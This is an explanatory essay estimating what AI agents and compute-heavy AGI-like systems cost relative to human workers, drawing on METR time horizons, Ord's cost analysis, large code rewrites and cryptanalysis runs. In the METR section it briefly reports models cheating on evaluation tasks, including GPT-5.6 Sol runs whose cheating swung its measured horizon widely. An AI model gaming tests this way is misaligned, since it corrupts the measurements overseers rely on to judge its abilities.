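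The "ultra" setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 runs four agents by default and uses more tokens. It raised Sol's score from 88.8% to 91.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 90.4% to 92.2% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. That removed 28% of the failures on the first test and 19% on the second. So running several agents can improve the results of even a strong model, if the customer pays for them.

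### Measured returns on longer tasks

The study by McFadyen and colleagues is the most careful comparison of these returns across different kinds of work. It used FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, along with SWE-Bench Pro, which involves changing real software, and HealthBench, which grades answers to health questions against criteria written by doctors. The table shows the average gain from raising each test's usual token budget. The last column shows the gain from splitting the larger budget into ten separate attempts instead of using it for one long attempt.

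| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Further gain from ten attempts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 18.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 28.3 |

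Computation does help with programming, though the two software tests show only small gains beyond their usual budgets, which are already very large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from one million to ten million tokens raised performance on these tests by about 25%. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, but 600 times as many tokens added almost nothing. Ten attempts appear to help a lot, but only because the score counts the best one, and a patient given ten answers would not know which to follow. The FrontierMath figures are the least certain, since the study used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

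AISI's main finding is that newer models gain more from extra computation. It first reported this in March 2026 for hacking tasks, on which older models improved less at high budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the later study stopped improving early, while the newer ones generally kept improving. The gain comes mostly from solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently.

This applies to long runs. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget into separate attempts. On FrontierMath, three of them (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) did worse with separate attempts than with one long attempt. The advice to "just run it a hundred times" may be becoming outdated for work that requires many steps.

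AISI also estimated the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks, at a success rate of 80%. It was about two hours of a skilled person's work with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget, so a forecaster who tested only at the lower budget would have underestimated the speed of progress. The 14-hour figure is uncertain, because AISI has said elsewhere that without the 2.5 million cap, the models succeed so often on its tasks that it can't calculate a time horizon.

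What these results imply for the cost ratio depends on why a model uses more computation. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates cases where the job is longer, and would also take a person more hours, from cases where the model uses more computation for the same job. Only the second makes AI more expensive relative to a person.

AISI found that across 289 software and hacking tasks, the fewest tokens any agent used to succeed rose roughly as a power of the time a person would need, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. With an exponent of 1, a ten-hour task takes ten times as many tokens as a one-hour task but also saves ten times the wages, so the ratio of the AI's cost to the wages saved stays the same. With an exponent of 0.7, the longer task takes only about five times as many tokens, so the ratio halves. On this evidence, longer jobs alone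 don't make AI more expensive relative to human labour.

In AISI's estimates, giving the same model 20 times the token budget let it complete tasks only seven times as long, so the allowance per hour of human work rose from 1.25 million tokens to about 3.6 million. These are upper limits, and many runs would use fewer tokens. Still, the argument for an expensive first version depends on this pattern, in which the same model can do harder work but needs more tokens per hour of human work. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* suggests that most of the progress in 2025 was probably in completing longer tasks at a similar cost relative to people. It makes an exception for some of the advances behind that year's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which used much more computation relative to the human cost.

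### What it has not reliably bought

Extra computation on a task doesn't change the model's weights, so whatever the model works out is lost when the task ends unless other software saves it. By late 2026 that software had become much better. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental feature for its coding tool that keeps notes from one context window to the next and lets the model search earlier windows. Astra is also better than Sol at using long texts. On a test of finding particular passages in 500,000 to a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3% and Sol scored 73.8%.

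Anthropic tested a similar kind of memory in June by having models play Slay the Spire, a deck-building card game. Keeping files between sessions improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved the older Claude Opus 4.8's. If notes count as memory, then the claim that these systems have no lasting memory is out of date. How much notes help depends on whether the model writes down the right thing and looks it up at the right moment, and paying for more reasoning guarantees neither.

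Notes are also a poor substitute for learning on the job. A bookkeeper who has spent a year with a client spots an odd invoice without checking a file. A model can reread everything it wrote about the client, using more computation as the file grows, but doing the work hasn't made it a better bookkeeper. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that it can learn an unfamiliar game very quickly within one session, and the Slay the Spire result shows that Fable 5 can carry something useful between sessions. Neither is close to the months of gradual improvement an employer expects from a new employee.

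Judgement is the hardest of the three to assess, because a field without a verifier is also hard to test. HealthBench gives the best direct evidence. McFadyen and colleagues found that when they counted the last answer a model submitted instead of its best one, scores fell most on HealthBench, because models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, where models can run the code, models kept correct answers once they found them. AISI likewise finds that more computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, and little when feedback is weak.

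The same divide may affect training. Ord points out that reinforcement learning works only for abilities that a developer can check and cares enough to train. The difference between Sol and Astra fits this fairly well. Astra's score rose from 22.4% to 64.6% on a set of scientific computing tasks and from 78.5% to 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws. It rose only from 60.5% to 63.4% on a test of professional health questions and from 47.4% to 50% on OpenAI's own design tasks. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

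The newest models have not clearly closed the gap between producing work and judging it. Claude Fable 5.2 still relied on Ethan Mollick to notice its lapses of taste when it worked on his website, and more computation would have given him more versions to judge. If a firm buys 100 drafts of a business plan and a manager paid $120 an hour spends 15 minutes on each, choosing between them costs $3,000, on top of the cost of generating them.

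## What a compute-heavy AGI-like system would look like

A system that combined all of these methods would work more like a contractor than a chatbot. A customer would hand over a whole job, agree on a price or a spending limit, and get the result hours or days later. Suppose a bank wants to move its payment software to a newer programming language. The job might go like this:

1. The bank supplies the old program, its tests, a deadline and a spending limit.
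2. A few agents running the strongest available model study the program and write a plan and a set of rules, which they save in files that every agent can read.
3. These lead agents divide the work among hundreds or thousands of others. Each gets one piece of the program, the relevant notes, and tools such as a compiler.
4. More agents look for mistakes in each finished piece, and a verifier runs the tests. Work that fails goes back into the queue.
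5. The lead agents put the pieces together, update the shared files, and repeat the process until the whole program passes or the money runs out.
6. Somebody at the bank decides whether to accept the result.

Most of the agents would use the same model, so one group of chips in a data center could serve many of them at once, while ordinary servers ran the tests.

The shared files are the system's memory, and good memory can improve results and save money. GPT-6 Astra's run on the ARC-AGI-3 games cost about $19,000 in OpenAI's setup, which preserved its reasoning between moves. The standard setup cost about $26,000 and produced a much lower score.

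Customers would probably prefer to pay by the job, because they can't predict how many tokens a job will take or check whether the agents needed them all. A seller who charged only for successful jobs would have to recover the cost of the failures.

Such a system would be AGI-like only if the same arrangement also worked for bookkeeping, law, management and most other skilled work. Rewriting a program is one of the easiest cases, because the old program shows what the new one should do.

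### What it would cost

Suppose the system runs 1,000 agents, each agent writes 50 tokens a second, and output costs $50 per million tokens. Then

1,000 × 50 × 3,600 = 180 million tokens an hour

180 × $50 = $9,000 an hour

That would pay 75 engineers at $120 an hour. A job that took five days would cost about $1.1 million.

The price is realistic but slightly out of date. Anthropic's price list for its 5.1 models gives $50 per million output tokens for Claude Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the price to $40 for its two newest models on November 9. At $40, the system costs $7,200 an hour, enough to pay 60 engineers.

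Whether the system is overpriced depends on how much work the 1,000 agents get done:

| Work done in an hour | What people would cost | Cost ratio at $50 | Cost ratio at $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as 20 engineers | $2,400 | 3.75 | 3 |
| As much as 75 engineers | $9,000 | 1 | 0.8 |
| As much as 200 engineers | $24,000 | 0.38 | 0.3 |

The system is clearly overpriced if it does the work of 20 engineers and a bargain if it does the work of 200, both before and after the November price cut. The number of agents is weak evidence of which row applies, because many of them may be checking each other's work or repeating failed attempts.

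Anthropic's price list also includes a batch mode, which halved the price of Mythos 5.1's output to $25 for customers who could wait for their results. That would suit a job like reviewing 10,000 separate files, but it would be a poor fit for an agent that has to see the result of each step before choosing the next.

### The port of Bun

Several projects in 2026 had some parts of this system. The closest match is the port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to port about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. At peak, about 64 agents were running at once.

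Sumner first spent about three hours working out with the model how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. The model saved the results as a guide for the other agents. One agent then wrote each piece of new code, and at least two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the author's reasoning, so that they wouldn't simply accept its assumptions.

The first attempt to run this on every file went wrong in about two minutes, because agents that shared a workspace were undoing each other's changes. Sumner rewrote their instructions and split them among four workspaces. For most of the 11 days he read the agents' output, and when he found a recurring mistake he changed the process that had caused it.

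The verifier was Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. The tests were written in a third language, so they worked on the new version without being rewritten. Sumner merged the new code once it passed them all on all six types of computer that Bun supports. The new version still had 19 known faults that the old one didn't, mostly where code looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

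The port was expensive, with tokens costing around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, or $720,000 at $120 an hour. That gives a cost ratio of 0.23, before counting his own time and the later repairs. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his estimate may be biased in the product's favor. Even so, the port was almost certainly not overpriced, because a single engineer would have had to write nearly 400 lines an hour to finish it for the same money, in about 1,375 hours.

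It probably didn't save the company $555,000, though. Sumner writes that the team would never have spent a year on a port. The realistic alternative was to keep fixing the old code one bug at a time.

Sumner's token counts also make it possible to check the imaginary costing. The agents wrote 690 million output tokens. They read 5.9 billion tokens of new input and 72 billion tokens of cached input, which is text that the system has already processed and that sellers therefore charge much less for. His total fits prices of $10 per million for new input, $50 for output and $1 for cached input:

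$59,000 + $34,500 + $72,000 = $165,500

Output made up only about a fifth of the bill, so an estimate based on output alone leaves out most of the cost. But the assumed rate of 50 tokens a second was far too high, since 64 agents would each have averaged about 11 over the 11 days. The two errors nearly cancel. If all 64 agents had run throughout, the port would have cost about $9.80 per agent-hour, compared with $9 in the imaginary system. The real cost per agent-hour was somewhat higher than $9.80, because 64 was the peak number of agents.

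Other work can cost more. *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports an average of $26.54 and 44 minutes per task at the model's maximum setting. That is about $36 an hour for one agent, or $36,000 an hour for 1,000 agents, which would have to do the work of 300 engineers to match the cost of employing them. Prices can also fall within months. Anthropic now charges 20 cents per million cached tokens for Fable 5.2, and at that model's prices the tokens for the Bun port would cost about $89,000.

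### GitHub's rewrite

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, moved the software that runs its Copilot coding agent to Rust more gradually. The new version has more than 800,000 lines and took about 14 and a half weeks. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who led the work, says it took about $120,000 in tokens and roughly three weeks of his time. He estimates that a whole team would have needed a year or two without agents.

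The team replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases while the product stayed in use. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 batches of changes, which automated tests and people checked. No person read all of the new code. GitHub advertised the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections that other programs use.

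Three weeks of Toub's time at $120 an hour adds about $14,000 to the bill. If "a whole team" means five engineers for one year, the human cost is $1.2 million and the cost ratio is 0.11. Even if his colleagues also put in 2,000 hours, which is probably a high estimate, the ratio is only 0.31, so this project too was expensive but not overpriced. As with Bun, the saving is partly hypothetical, because a rewrite this size "wasn't affordable before agents", according to the summary of *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026).

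Both projects had a working program to copy and a large set of tests. Engineer's Codex points out that new software is harder because nobody has settled how it should behave. A test can't show whether a screen feels right or whether a feature should exist. The low ratios are therefore weak evidence of what a system would cost for work without a good verifier.

### Breaking ciphers

The third example, an attack on a digital signature scheme called HAWK, needed a rarer skill. Digital signatures let a computer check that a message or website is authentic, and HAWK was designed to resist attack by quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

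A group of agents had access to published research and mathematical software. One of them rejected the crucial idea as unworkable, but another found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until both accepted the result. The agents also wrote a program that carries out the attack, which made it easy to check. For a small version of HAWK, the attack cuts the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but their keys would have to be twice as long to be as secure as people had thought.

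The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography. Most of the human input was project management, such as advice on how to keep track of ideas.

At METR's estimate of $143.61 an hour for a human expert, $100,000 buys about 700 hours, or four months of full-time work. The HAWK run was overpriced only if a cryptographer could have found the attack in less time. It probably was not, because HAWK had already survived two rounds of expert review over two years. However, nobody knows how many hours the reviewers spent looking, and the cost of a success should include similar runs that found nothing. If one in five such runs succeeded, each successful attack would cost $500,000, or about 21 months of an expert's time.

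Anthropic's second run also cost about $100,000, but its value for the money was less clear. It targeted a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. At first the model kept reporting that there was nothing left to find, and a researcher had to keep prompting it to look for something new. After about a billion output tokens, it had an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. The improved attack is still completely impractical, so nobody can confirm it by running it.

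The model took a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. Anthropic's staff spent several hundred hours learning the cryptography, checking the result and writing the paper. If they spent 300 hours, that adds $43,000 and brings the total to the price of about 1,000 hours of expert work. A specialist might have found the improvement in less time, so the run may have cost more than hiring one.

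### How many could run, and who would get them

The number of copies of a system that can run at once is

number of copies = available compute / compute per copy

Suppose a developer's computers can complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second. By Epoch AI's square-root pattern, a model trained with that much computation uses about 10<sup>13</sup> operations per token, so the same computers can produce about 1.2 million tokens a second. If one copy of the model could do a person's job at the pace of speech, about three tokens a second, the developer could run about 400,000 copies.

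The 1,000-agent system writes 50,000 tokens a second, so the same computers could run only 24 such systems. Together they would do the work of 480 people if each did the work of 20, or 4,800 if each did the work of 200. The systems could run day and night, about 4.4 times as many hours as a full-time employee works in a year, so they could replace roughly 2,100 employees in the first case and 21,000 in the second.

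These figures are upper limits for that set of computers. Chips rarely reach their full speed when generating text, because they spend much of the time fetching the model's weights from memory. Reading input also takes computation. A company with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many systems.

A bigger training run would usually allow more copies as well. By the same square-root pattern, a model trained with 100 times as much computation needs only ten times as much per token. Computers that could finish the larger training run in the same 100 days could therefore run ten times as many copies. That gain would disappear if the new system also used ten times as many tokens per job.

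An extra 2,100 workers would have no visible effect on a national economy, but they could matter a great deal to one AI company's research department. So few copies would go to whoever gains most from each hour of their work. The developer would have an advantage because it gets access first and pays only the running cost, with no markup.

The 2026 projects fit this pattern. Anthropic ran the cryptography projects itself and already owned Bun, while Microsoft sells the Copilot tool that GitHub's engineers used. None of them shows that an outside customer would pay $100,000 for one job, and the companies' real costs may have been below the list prices.

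The first outside buyers would probably have a valuable problem and a reliable way to check the answer. An intelligence agency might pay several times an expert's wage to break a cipher within a month. Large software companies are also likely buyers, for work such as the recent rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord that Engineer's Codex lists. An employer with ordinary office work would have much less reason to buy.

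### The case for modest hardware

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argues that human-level AI could run on very modest hardware. He starts from the brain's roughly 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each carries between 0.1 and one signal a second on average, for a total of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> signals a second. If a computer needs about one operation to match each signal, 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second should be enough. A single Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end graphics card for video games, can perform 8.3 × 10<sup>13</sup>.

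Byrnes considers 10<sup>14</sup> a cautious upper limit, because a program doesn't have to copy the brain's wiring. Evolution had to build everything out of nerve cells, and a group of 100 may do something a programmer could write as a few simple steps. For similar reasons, he thinks counting synapses overstates the brain's information capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

He isn't worried about electricity either. The brain runs on about 20 watts. Electricity for a computer that used 1,000 times as much power would cost $2 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, far below the minimum wage in rich countries.

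On this view, the 1,000-agent system is extremely wasteful. It performs about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, which is 250 times Byrnes's limit per person if it does the work of 20 people. The developer in the earlier example could run 120,000 human-level workers at Byrnes's limit, instead of 480.

Several readers thought Byrnes had underestimated the hardware. One objected that a graphics card reaches full speed only when it multiplies large blocks of numbers. With a network like the brain's, the card would mostly be waiting for data from memory, so the job would take about 100 cards. Another reader, a computer engineer, estimated that storing 68 trillion connections at one byte each would take about 960 data-center chips, and that the whole machine might cost $50 million. Byrnes replied that this assumes a program must represent every nerve cell separately, which he doubts.

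The disagreement greatly changes the cost ratio. Suppose the hardware lasts five years and does one engineer's work around the clock. A hundred cards at $2,000 each would cost about $5 an hour, plus a similar amount for electricity. The $50 million machine would cost more than $1,100 an hour before electricity, giving a cost ratio of about 9.5. So even an argument based on the brain can imply an overpriced AGI if the program has to imitate the brain closely.

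The more serious difficulty is that nobody has written the program that Byrnes has in mind. The brain shows that human-level thinking is possible on 20 watts, but not how to do it on a chip, and his estimate covers only running the system, not training it. If developers first reach AGI by running many models like today's, it could start out very expensive, and his argument would suggest how far the price could eventually fall. If somebody finds a more efficient algorithm first, AGI might cost less than a worker's salary from the day it appears.

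## What AI agents cost compared with people

The Bun and GitHub projects are single cases, and companies are more likely to publicize projects that went well. METR has broader data because it has run more than two dozen AI models on tasks that skilled people have also done. Its data can be used to compare the cost of running the models with what it would have cost to pay people for the same work.

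### The 50% time horizon

A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. When it succeeds, it is usually several times faster than the person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR measures a model's horizon in three steps:

1. It pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.
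2. It gives the model a set of tools and runs it six times on each task, within a limit on tokens and time. The tasks have clear criteria that a program can score, and staff look through suspicious runs for cheating.
3. It fits a logistic curve, which predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

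where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half whatever *b* is. If *h* is eight hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

The people METR hires have not seen the project before. A two-hour task is therefore one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the code might finish sooner and cost less.

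### The 2026 figures

In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the next model, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours within weeks, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

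The interval is so wide because METR is running out of hard tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But it had measured human times for only five of those 31. It now warns that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable.

The results also depend on how cheating is counted. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports three time horizons that METR calculated for GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of the three robust.

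In November METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. Huxiu's September figure for the same model was only 12 hours. Most of the human times for METR's new tasks are estimates, so "a working week" is a rough figure.

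METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Increasing an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

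### Ord's hourly costs

METR's headline figures don't account for cost. METR lets a model keep working until more tokens no longer help, and sometimes well beyond that point, so the total cost may be higher than was needed to get the result.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord tried to work out the hourly cost of AI agents. He defined this as the cost of doing a task at the model's 50% horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. If a model with a two-hour horizon spends $20 on a two-hour task, its hourly cost is $10. The hours are hours of human work, so the result can be compared directly with an hourly wage.

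He used a chart that METR had published with its results for GPT-5. The chart shows how long a horizon each model reaches as METR lets it spend more on each task. Both axes are logarithmic. If *C* is the spending per task, *h* the horizon and *k* the hourly cost, then *k* = *C*/*h*, and

log *h* = log *C* − log *k*

Points with the same hourly cost therefore lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, and lower hourly costs give lines further to the left. Human engineers follow the line for about $120 an hour fairly closely, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The models' curves rise steeply at first and then flatten out.

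Ord found the point on each model's curve where its hourly cost is lowest, which he calls the sweet spot. Up to that point, spending 1% more lengthens the horizon by more than 1%, and beyond it by less. The lowest hourly costs ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, which is still only a third of what an engineer costs.

Near the limit of their ability, the same models were much more expensive. Grok 4's cost rose from 40 cents an hour to $13 by the time its curve flattened. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or about $10 and $240 per task, so a horizon 2.7 times as long required 25 times the spending. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, or $525 per task, and would fail half the time. An engineer would charge $180 for the same task.

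Ord then compared the models at their sweet spots and at their saturation points, the points on each curve where it takes 10% more spending to lengthen the horizon by 1%. At both points, models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. He saw moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, part of METR's trend came from spending that could not keep growing, and practical use would fall further and further behind the record. He compared the record-setting models to Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible rather than what is practical.

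He acknowledged several weaknesses in this analysis. METR estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the price of o1, an unusually expensive model, so he suspected that the true costs were several times lower. He advised against relying on the finding that these models cost as much as people. The chart also covered only a few models, and he compared cost with horizon length, not release date. Some models gave no answer until their budget had nearly run out, which made it hard to see where their curves flattened.

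Epoch AI adds that every model in the comparison was among the best available when it was released. The analysis therefore shows what a new ability costs when it first appears, not a year later.

### The same data, task by task

A reanalysis of METR's data, posted on LessWrong in 2026, reached the opposite conclusion about the trend. For each model, it used the tasks that the model had completed and whose length was within about a quarter of the model's horizon. It estimated the cost of each run from the number of tokens, rather than reading costs from a chart, and divided that by METR's figure for what a person would cost.

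Current leading models typically cost about 3% as much as a human for the same work. At $120 an hour for an engineer, that is $3.60 for an hour's worth of work. The ratio had not risen as the models' time horizons grew from minutes to hours. Including failed runs raised the ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were also expensive, but made little difference for most other models.

The 3% figure is approximate because METR's data give only the total number of tokens per run, and the reanalysis used an assumed split of half input and half output. In the Bun port, output was less than 1% of the tokens and most of the input was cheap cached text, so the same assumption would have made that bill about 14 times too high. In the reanalysis, the method gave reasonable results for a few runs with known costs, but the error could be large for some agents, and it probably makes AI look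 too expensive.

An error in the human times could instead raise the ratio. If METR overestimates the time people need by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the human cost is also 2.3 times too high, and the ratio rises from 3% to about 7%.

According to the reanalysis, Ord's method greatly overstates hourly costs because it divides the price of one task by the length of another. The chart's budget is the most a model may spend on any task, and a model's horizon comes from a curve fitted to all its results. As the budget rises, GPT-5 begins to complete some tasks that take people between four and 16 hours. Those successes raise the whole curve, including the point where it crosses 50%. Ord's method then divides a budget large enough for a four-hour task by a horizon of about an hour and a half.

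GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours typically cost $1.29, but it needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range. Across models, the reanalysis found that this method gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times the typical cost of successful runs. Because the error varies so much between models, it could also create a false trend.

This criticism seems right about what individual tasks cost. Ord's number is still useful as a measure of how much a buyer must be prepared to spend on any task to get a model's full horizon, but most tasks cost far less.

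The reanalysis has a selection problem of its own. Among tasks of a given length, models may succeed mainly on those that are cheap for them. The 3% figure would then describe the easiest work, and the tasks a model failed might have cost far more to complete. The reanalysis acknowledges this and puts more weight on the trend than on the level.

A further test avoids much of the problem by counting a run as a success only if the model completes the task and spends less than a fixed share of the human cost. Horizons were somewhat shorter with the limit at 1/32 of the human cost, or about 3%, but the doubling time since 2024 was between 3.0 and 3.3 months with every limit tested and with no limit. Fewer models meet the strictest limit, so that trend depends on fewer data points.

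A buyer could apply such a limit by stopping every run that reaches it, without knowing in advance which tasks will be cheap. At the time horizon measured under the limit, half the attempts succeed and each attempt costs at most 1/32 of the human cost, so a success costs at most 1/16 of the human cost, or about 6%, before anyone checks the work. This is the best evidence that higher spending relative to wages has not been driving METR's trend.

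Ord commented on a draft of the reanalysis, though that doesn't mean he agrees with it. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a February 2026 forum discussion of his essays, cautiously states his claim in its introduction as the cost of agents' tasks "may be growing even faster" than the tasks' length.

Neither analysis shows what would happen if companies deliberately spent more on agents. If an agent costs 3% as much as a person, a company could spend about 33 times as much before the costs were equal. In AISI's hacking tests, increasing the token budget 20-fold roughly tripled the token allowance per hour of human work, which would raise an agent's cost from 3% to about 9% of the human cost. According to the reanalysis, the first AI with human-level intelligence could cost more than people, but cheap versions will probably follow soon afterwards.

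### The cost of failure

A model fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon, and more often on longer ones. To see how this affects the price, suppose the model has the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work. Its chance of success then halves with each additional horizon length, from 1/2 on a task one horizon long to 1/4 at two horizon lengths and 1/8 at three.

If a verifier recognizes failures for free and the model can simply try again, it needs 2<sup>*t*/*h*</sup> attempts on average for each success. With *a* as the cost of one attempt divided by the human cost of the task,

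cost ratio per success = *a* × 2<sup>*t*/*h*</sup>

For *a* = 0.03, the ratio of the agent's cost to a person's is 0.06 at one horizon length, 0.24 at three, and 0.96 at five, so the two cost the same at about five horizon lengths. If the horizon is a 40-hour week, the agent is cheaper than a person on software tasks of up to about 200 hours, or five weeks.

That result depends on free checking. If a person has to examine every attempt, the cost of the examination counts every time. With *v* as the cost of one check divided by the human cost of the task,

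cost ratio per success = (*a* + *v*) × 2<sup>*t*/*h*</sup>

| Cost of checking one attempt, as a share of the human cost | Cost parity, in horizon lengths | Task length at parity, if the horizon is 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.1 | 200 hours |
| 5% | 3.6 | 150 hours |
| 10% | 2.9 | 120 hours |
| 25% | 1.8 | 73 hours |
| 50% | 0.9 | 37 hours |

If checking the agent's work takes half as long as doing the task, the agent costs more than a person even on tasks at its own horizon. Cheaper tokens would barely help, because each attempt costs 53% as much as having a person do the task, and checking accounts for 50 of those 53 percentage points.

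Parity comes at the same point for a firm that tries the agent only once and gives the task to an employee if it fails. The attempt and the check cost *a* + *v* and save the employee's time with probability 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>, so the attempt is worth making if that probability is greater than *a* + *v*.

Retrying also works less well than the formula suggests, because attempts at the same task are not independent. METR reports that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it has a 50% chance per attempt on the mixed third, three attempts would complete about 63% of all the tasks, compared with 88% if every attempt were an independent 50% chance. More attempts could not raise the total above 67%. A sensible buyer would hand the task to a person after two or three failures.

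The halving rule may be too pessimistic about long tasks. Under that rule, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of almost four hours, but Huxiu's figure for Astra at 80% is only 70 minutes. A logistic curve through Huxiu's two points (50% at 12 hours and 80% at 70 minutes) falls more slowly at long lengths and gives a 28% chance of success at five horizon lengths, instead of 3%. Each success would then cost about 11% of the human cost, still far below parity. But very few tasks are that long, so nobody has good data on which curve is right.

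Failures that the check misses can cost more than the tokens. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks of its horizon length and fails 50, and the check misses 5% of those failures. If repairing each missed failure costs five times as much as having a person do the original task, repairs add 25% of the human cost to each success, while computation adds 6%.

METR's human times come mainly from successful attempts, so the human cost largely leaves out the hours of people who gave up or got the task wrong. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed human attempts, the models' time horizons rose by 28–47%.

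The formula also suggests that, on well-tested software work, AI may go from far more expensive than an employee to slightly cheaper within a few months. For a task ten times as long as the AI's horizon, it puts the cost per success at about 31 times the human cost. If the horizon doubles in 3.6 months and an attempt still costs 3% of the human cost, the same task is then only five times as long as the horizon, and each success costs slightly less than the human cost.

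### Software, and work without tests

When current agents can do a software task that has good tests, they usually do it for a small fraction of a programmer's wage. The main limit on their use for such tasks is ability, so the evidence here goes against the idea that agents will be able to do the work before they are affordable.

AI agents cost more relative to people on whole projects than on single tasks. The ratio of agent cost to human cost was about 0.23 for the Bun port and between 0.11 and 0.31 for GitHub's rewrite, depending on how much staff time is counted. Both ratios are far below 1 but well above the 0.03 for METR's runs. Each of those runs is an attempt at one self-contained task, whereas the cost of a project also includes planning, reviews and repairs.

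Work inside AI companies is a harder test because it is less tidy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. The 46% success rate suggests a time horizon of a few hours rather than a working week.

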